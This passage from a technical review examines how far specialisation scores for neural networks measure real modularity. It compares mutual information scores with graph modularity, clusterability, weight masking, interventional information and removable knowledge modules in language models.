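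### What a score is worth after training has optimised it

Standard training does not target the specialisation score, so a real division of labour between filters is one possible explanation for an unusually high value. When training rewards the score, or something close to it, a high value shows that the training worked, but it is much weaker evidence for any further property that the score was supposed to indicate.

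Rewarding networks for a high selectivity index can make the index less informative. Leavitt and Morcos checked it against precision, the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to one class. The two moved together under penalties and mild rewards, but less consistently in ResNet20 under strong rewards. A possible cause is that a unit can reach an index of 1.00 by responding to very few images of one class, a weakness Gale and colleagues also pointed out. A unit that responds to ten cat images and nothing else has a precision of only 0.11 over its top 1,000 images.

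That unit would not get a high mutual information score, but training could exploit the MIS in other ways. With 64 filters and ten classes, a layer could have 55 perfect plane detectors and one perfect detector for each of the other classes. It would have the maximum MIS and could reach 100% accuracy, although 54 of its filters would be redundant. The classification loss would not prevent this, since one good detector per class is enough to keep the loss low.

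Some methods train on a quantity very close to the one they might later report. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), like the object-part method of 2018, uses the negative of a mutual information as the loss for each filter, so a high value of it after training would show only that the loss had gone down. The class-specific gate is less direct because it never computes the MIS, but it rewards filters for serving the classes assigned to them. PICNN's group-only accuracy is closer to its training target than its MIS is, since the interpretation pathway trains that accuracy almost directly.

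A researcher who trains a network to lower a score also cannot conclude from a low value that the network has no specialised parts. The CIFAR-10 networks with an index near zero still classified about as well as standard ones, so they must have held information about the classes in a form the index could not detect.

Evidence has to come from a measure that training did not optimise, such as precision in the 2020 experiments or the damage to other classes after the plane filters are removed. A measure too similar to the optimised one will improve along with it. For example, accuracy without the group distinguished PICNN from its Gumbel-Softmax variant, but the MIS and group-only accuracy barely did.

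## Direct tests of modularity and how they differ from the score

A direct test of modularity has to start with a proposed division of the network into parts, which the MIS doesn't provide. Some researchers then use the connections between the parts, or the behaviour of their units, to judge how separate the parts are. Others remove a part and measure what the network can still do. The results of these methods often disagree with each other and with the MIS.

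### Connections within and between parts

Network science defines a module as a set of nodes with dense connections to each other and sparse connections to everything else. In a neural network the nodes are units, and the strength of a connection is usually the absolute size of its weight. A widely used measure of how well a division fits this definition is the Q score:

Q = Σ (e_m − a_m²)

The sum runs over the modules. For module m, e_m is the share of all connection strength that lies inside the module, and a_m is the share of all connection ends that belong to its units. If connections formed without regard to the modules, the expected share inside would be a_m².

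Suppose a network has two equal modules, with 40% of the connection strength inside each and 20% between them. Each module has half of the connection ends, so Q is 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30. Q would be 0.50 if nothing connected the modules, and about zero for a division made without regard to the connections. A network's Q is the highest value that any division of it gives. Like the MIS, Q has a maximum that depends on the number of categories, which is 1 − 1/k for k modules.

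The normalised cut, or n-cut, is lower for better divisions. To calculate it, divide the strength of the connections leaving each module by the total strength of the connections at the module's units, counting internal connections once for each end, and add up the results. In the example, each module contributes 0.2/1.0, so the n-cut is 0.4. Completely separate modules have an n-cut of zero, and a division into k equal modules that ignores the connections has an n-cut of about k − 1.

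In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used the n-cut to look for 12 modules in trained networks. In their convolutional networks, each node is a filter, and the strength of a connection is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that a filter in the next layer applies to this filter's feature map. Any uneven set of weights allows some division that looks better than average, so they shuffled the weights within each layer, usually 50 times, and searched each shuffled copy for modules. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than the copies, the arrangement of its weights must be responsible, because the copies contain the same weights.

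Their small convolutional networks had n-cuts of 10.90 to 10.95 before training, close to the 11 expected without any structure. Training usually lowered the n-cut, but trained networks did not consistently have lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies. VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 typically did not, except when training combined dropout with pruning, which deletes most of the weights. Six large ImageNet networks, including ResNet-18, reliably had lower n-cuts than 99 out of 100 copies.

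A network can be more modular than expected by chance and still not be modular in the everyday sense. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), divided fully connected networks into four modules. Ten networks trained on handwritten digits without dropout had an average n-cut of 2.00, against 2.04 for their shuffled copies, and seven of the ten had a lower n-cut than all 320 copies. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

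The n-cut and the MIS have no input in common. The n-cut uses the weights without any images, so it cannot show what a module does. It also leaves out the biases, the constants that units add to their inputs, so a filter whose bias keeps it permanently off would still count as connected. The MIS uses images and labels, and it describes a single layer, where the filters have no connections to each other that a graph measure could use.

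Filan and colleagues tested whether a task with separable jobs leads to separable weights. They put two digits side by side in one image and labelled it with the last digit of their sum. A network could solve this by reading each digit with different neurons and then combining the results. In the control task, both digits were the same and the label was that digit. Networks trained on the sum were more clusterable than the controls when each network was compared with its shuffled copies, but their n-cuts were not lower. Convolutional filters respond to a pattern wherever it appears, so for convolutional networks Filan and colleagues put the two digits in different colour channels instead. The networks trained on the sum were then somewhat more clusterable on both measures.

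### Units that respond alike and units that act alike

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, calculated Q from the behaviour of units instead of their weights. They linked every pair of units in a layer, set the strength of each link to the similarity of the two units' functions, and searched for the division of units into groups with the highest Q.

Researchers can define similar function in different ways. Upstream measures compare how images affect two units, for example through the covariance of their activations. Downstream measures compare how the two units affect the network's output, for example by testing whether small changes in each alter the outputs in similar ways. If two filters both respond to blue backgrounds, but one raises the score for planes and the other raises the score for ships, an upstream measure would group them and a downstream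 measure would separate them. If a wing detector and a propeller detector respond to different images but both raise the score for planes, a downstream measure would group them and an upstream measure would separate them.

Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks on handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. They used two upstream and two downstream measures, each with and without normalisation, which gave eight divisions of every layer. They had expected the divisions to be broadly consistent. Upstream divisions usually agreed with each other, as did downstream ones, but upstream and downstream divisions agreed little. The same gap existed in untrained networks, and training narrowed it only slightly.

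The MIS is an upstream measure because it relates activations to what the image shows, not to what the network does with them. Sorting filters by their best class therefore groups them by upstream behaviour, which might not match a grouping by effect. The evidence for a mismatch comes from small fully connected networks, and the last convolutional layer could be different, since the final step learns to use whatever that layer's filters detect. If the layer's averages go straight to the final step, a researcher can check this by comparing the class with which each filter has the highest mutual information to the class for which it has the largest weight.

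The experiment also exposed a weakness in Q. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised Q more than either of the two weight penalties tested, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. They attribute the rise to dropout making units into near copies of each other, which then form tight groups. They add that this grouping has little to do with what people normally mean by a module.

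A hypothetical layer shows the same effect. If it has one perfect detector for each of ten classes, all pairs of detectors are equally similar, measured by the absolute correlation between their activations, so no division has a Q above zero. If it has six copies of each detector, dividing it into groups of copies gives a Q of 0.35. Duplication therefore raises Q but leaves the MIS unchanged, even though the copies add nothing to what the layer can do.

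### The weights that a task needs

Grouping whole units may be too coarse. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, compare units to wires because several computations can share a unit even if each uses its own weights. They therefore search for modules among individual weights.

One direct test of modularity is to train a network, freeze its weights, and then train a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. The mask's training rewards good performance on a chosen subtask and penalises every weight kept, so the surviving weights are roughly those that the subtask needs. Inverting the mask deletes only those weights and shows whether the network can do its other tasks without them.

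Csordás and colleagues looked for two properties: that different functions use different weights, and that the same function uses the same weights wherever the network needs it. In one test, a network received two pairs of two-digit numbers and had to give the last two digits of each pair's sum. Learning addition once and using it twice would have been the economical solution. These are the average results for a feedforward network, with the numbers of one pair set to zero while it added the other:

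| Weights kept | Accuracy on first sum | Accuracy on second sum |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for the first sum | 20% | 94% |
| Only those needed for the second sum | 1% | 100% |
| All except those needed for the second sum | 92% | 21% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time. The network had learned addition twice, in two nearly independent sets of weights. It is modular in that its parts can work alone, but it does not build a part once and reuse it, as an engineer would. In a second test, where addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

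They also applied the method to convolutional networks trained normally on CIFAR-10. They trained one mask on all ten classes and ten more masks, each with a different class left out. A weight that is kept in the first mask but removed when planes are left out seems to be needed only for planes. Deleting these weights greatly reduced accuracy on the left-out class and had little effect on the other nine. Without its plane weights, the network tended to classify planes as birds or ships, which often have the same blue background.

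This seems to contradict the 2020 ablation, in which a standard network still recognised planes after losing the filters that planes activated most. Both results could be right if class-specific weights belong to filters that serve several classes. A filter might use some weights to detect wings and others to detect wheels, and so have only modest mutual information with any class. Its entries in the matrix would then be low even though its weights are divided between classes.

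However, the mask method may overstate how exclusive the weights are to a class. When planes are missing from the mask's training images, every "plane" answer is a mistake, so training can favour deleting weights that raise the score for planes, even if those weights have other uses. Csordás and colleagues kept the output layer's connections to the missing class, which prevents only the simplest form of this deletion.

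### Separation without specialisation, and the reverse

If separate connections led to separate jobs, then training a network to have separate parts should make the parts specialise. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested this. They divided the units on both sides of a layer's weights into clusters and measured clusterability as

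C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

If two clusters have internal weights of 3 and 3, and the two weights between them are 1 and 1, C is (3² + 3²)/(3² + 3² + 1² + 1²) = 18/20, or 0.9. Random weights give a C of about 1/k for k clusters. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the best division into two clusters had a C of 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for random weights.

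They then trained networks with four clusters and an added reward for high clusterability. To find out what each cluster did, they ran the CIFAR-10 network with only one cluster switched on, then with only that cluster switched off. The first test shows whether a cluster is sufficient to recognise a class, and the second whether it is necessary. Because the same cluster stays on for every image, the choice of cluster cannot reveal the class, whereas the choice of group may do so in PICNN's group-only test.

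One cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, and another could recognise ships by itself. But clusters in networks trained without the reward also specialised in particular classes, so Golechha and colleagues concluded that the reward had not made clusters more specialised. The reward did make the circuits for each class smaller. When they pruned the connections that made no difference to each class, the remaining circuits had on average 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one.

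The intervention was narrow, which limits what we can conclude from the negative result. The reward acted against only 1,024 connections between clusters in a network with 271,424 parameters, so the other layers could still mix information from all the classes. Golechha and colleagues also suggest that specialisation may exist at a finer or coarser level than the one they examined.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, reached a similar conclusion using small networks whose structure they could control precisely. Structural modularity did not in general guarantee specialisation on any of several measures. Modules specialised only if features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when the network had few resources. Specialisation also changed over time, depending on when information reached the modules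 and how much could flow between them. An earlier version of the paper (2021) makes an exception for extreme levels of structural modularity. A moderately high Q is therefore weak evidence that the modules have different jobs.

Conversely, a group of neurons can be informative about a class and still need other groups to classify it. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, groups of neurons compete for images, and training rewards the network for choosing one group decisively for each image while using all the groups overall. In one version, only the chosen group is active during training. In another, all the groups are active during training, and the network is restricted to a single group only during testing. Both versions produced groups associated with particular classes, but only the first produced groups that worked well alone. In the second,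 the groups depended on one another. Mutual information with the class therefore does not establish independence, even when it is measured for whole modules.

### Sharing information and exchanging it

Two parts of a network can share information because they receive the same input, even if they exchange none. Mutual information is therefore an unreliable measure of how much the parts communicate, although parts with little mutual information presumably communicate little.

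A network might report whether an image contains a plane and, separately, whether the background is blue. The parts that compute these two outputs may be completely unconnected. But most planes appear against blue skies, so the activations of one part help to predict those of the other. Their mutual information is therefore well above zero, which would wrongly suggest that the parts depend on each other.

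Two parts of a network can have high mutual information without exchanging anything, because both get information from the same image. Subtracting the information they get from the image would also hide any real exchange. A trained network normally produces the same activations whenever it is given the same image, so once the image is known, nothing about either part is uncertain and their remaining mutual information is zero. This holds even when one part sends the other a result that the other uses and does not compute for itself.

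One remedy, which a group of researchers proposed in 2022, is to measure the information under intervention. Ordinary mutual information between parts B and C can be written as

I(B; C) = Σ p(b) p(c|b) ln [p(c|b) / p(c)]

where p(c|b) describes how C behaves on images that happen to give B the value b. The remedy replaces this with p(c|do(b)), which describes how C behaves when the researcher sets B to b regardless of the image. The values of b occur as often as they normally would, but they no longer have any relation to the image.

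Suppose B and C are on/off filters that respond to planes, and half of the images show planes. The mutual information between B and C is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, whether C copies B or detects planes independently. If the researcher sets B on or off at random, the interventional information is still 0.693 nats when C copies B. It is zero when C detects planes independently, because C still depends only on the image.

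The same argument applies to the mutual information matrix. A filter and a class label are related because both depend on what is in the picture, but neither affects the other. Activating a plane filter on a picture of a cat does not change the picture's true label, so the interventional information between any filter and the true label is always zero. Filters in the same convolutional layer also do not affect one another, even if they are all highly informative about planes.

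A useful intervention has to measure a filter's effect on the network's answer. For example, a network that always classifies ten equally common classes correctly might have two filters that each detect planes perfectly. The first entirely determines whether the network answers "plane", while the classifier gives the second a weight of zero. Both filters have 0.325 nats of mutual information with the label and the same amount with the network's answer, so replacing the label with the answer would not show which filter affects it. Under intervention, the first filter still has 0.325 nats with the answer and the second has none.

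The proposers had tested the measure only in a thought experiment with coin tosses, not yet in a neural network. They were unsure which values to use for the interventions and how to treat parts that span several layers. Setting a filter independently of the image can also produce combinations of activations that never normally occur, as ablation can when it sets a filter to zero. Finding the best division would require intervening on a very large number of possible parts, unless a measure that needs less computation could narrow the search.

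### Removable modules in language models

A more practical test is to remove a part and compare the result with a network that never learned the part's job. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues did this with language models in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026). The work, done at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, was meant to let developers remove dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, for most users while keeping it available to vetted ones.

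Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of neurons to every block of the model for each specialist subject. Training on virology text, for example, activates and updates the virology neurons, while the general neurons contribute to the prediction but are updated less often or not at all. When the model trains on general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes active too, so that the model performs well on general text with or without its modules. Deleting a subject's neurons after training should then remove the model's knowledge of that subject.

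In the first experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million parameters on children's stories about 48 topics and gave four of the topics a module each. For comparison, they trained five ordinary models, one on data without the four topics and four on data that included only one of them each. By deleting different modules, they could make the modular model perform almost identically to each of these five. With a topic's module in place, the modular model did as well on that topic as a model trained on everything.

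They repeated the test on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Removing modules again worked nearly as well as leaving the data out of training, and general performance stayed close to normal. They also retrained the models on the removed subjects to see how easily the knowledge came back. The modular model was about as resistant to this retraining as the models that had never seen the data. A model treated with MaxEnt, a method for removing knowledge after training, recovered the knowledge almost fully, which suggests that MaxEnt had suppressed it without deleting it.

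These comparisons would also strengthen ablation in image classifiers. After removing the plane filters, a researcher could compare the network with one trained without any planes, checking the accuracy of both on the other nine classes. Briefly retraining both on a few pictures of planes would then test whether the remaining filters still held most of what the network needs to recognise planes. If the ablated network relearned planes much faster than the other network learned them, the information was not confined to the plane filters. The MIS cannot show this, because it stays the same however much information about planes the rest of the network holds.

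These modules were created deliberately in training, so the experiments do not show that ordinary models contain similar ones. The independence is also one-way, because the general neurons work without the virology module, which was built to work with them. Roland and colleagues describe the research as preliminary and say that Anthropic has not applied it to production models. The separation held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters when each was compared with a model of the same size trained on all the data, but in absolute terms larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones.

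### A high score without modularity, and modularity without a score

Two invented networks show how far the MIS and modularity can come apart. Both assume noiseless on/off filters.

The first network has a perfect last layer, with one detector for each of ten equally common classes. Its MIS is 0.325 nats, the highest possible value. The layer before it is the four-filter binary layer described earlier. Class 6 has the pattern 0110 there, so its detector computes

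max(b₂ + b₃ − b₁ − b₄ − 1, 0)

where b₁ to b₄ are the activations of the four filters. The result is 1 for class 6 and 0 for every other class. The other nine detectors work in the same way, with plus signs for the ones in their pattern and minus signs for the zeros.

Removing the detector for class 6 makes the network fail on that class alone, so the last layer, which has a perfect score, would also pass an ablation test. But every detector depends on all four earlier filters, so removing b₄ alone would make half of the network's answers wrong. Even b₁, which is on for only two classes, is part of the calculation for all ten. All 40 connections between the two layers have the same strength, and no division of these layers into modules has a Q above zero.

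The second network solves a version of the two-colour task that Filan and colleagues designed. Each image contains a blue digit and a green digit, chosen independently with all ten values equally likely, and the class is the last digit of their sum. In every convolutional layer, one group of filters receives information only from the blue channel, and the other only from the green. In the last convolutional layer, each group has one perfect detector for each digit. Fully connected layers then use the two detected digits to compute the class.

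The convolutional layers have two parts with no connections between them, so dividing the filters by colour gives an n-cut of zero. If the blue filters are missing, the green ones still identify every green digit. The network is as modular as this task allows, since something has to combine the digits at the end.

Its MIS is zero because, as in the exclusive-or example, a blue and a green detector give information about the class only when combined. When the detector for a blue 3 is on, the green digit could still be anything, and so could the last digit of the sum. If the researcher labelled the images by their blue and green digits instead of the sum, each detector would match one label exactly, and the MIS of the same filters would rise to 0.325 nats.
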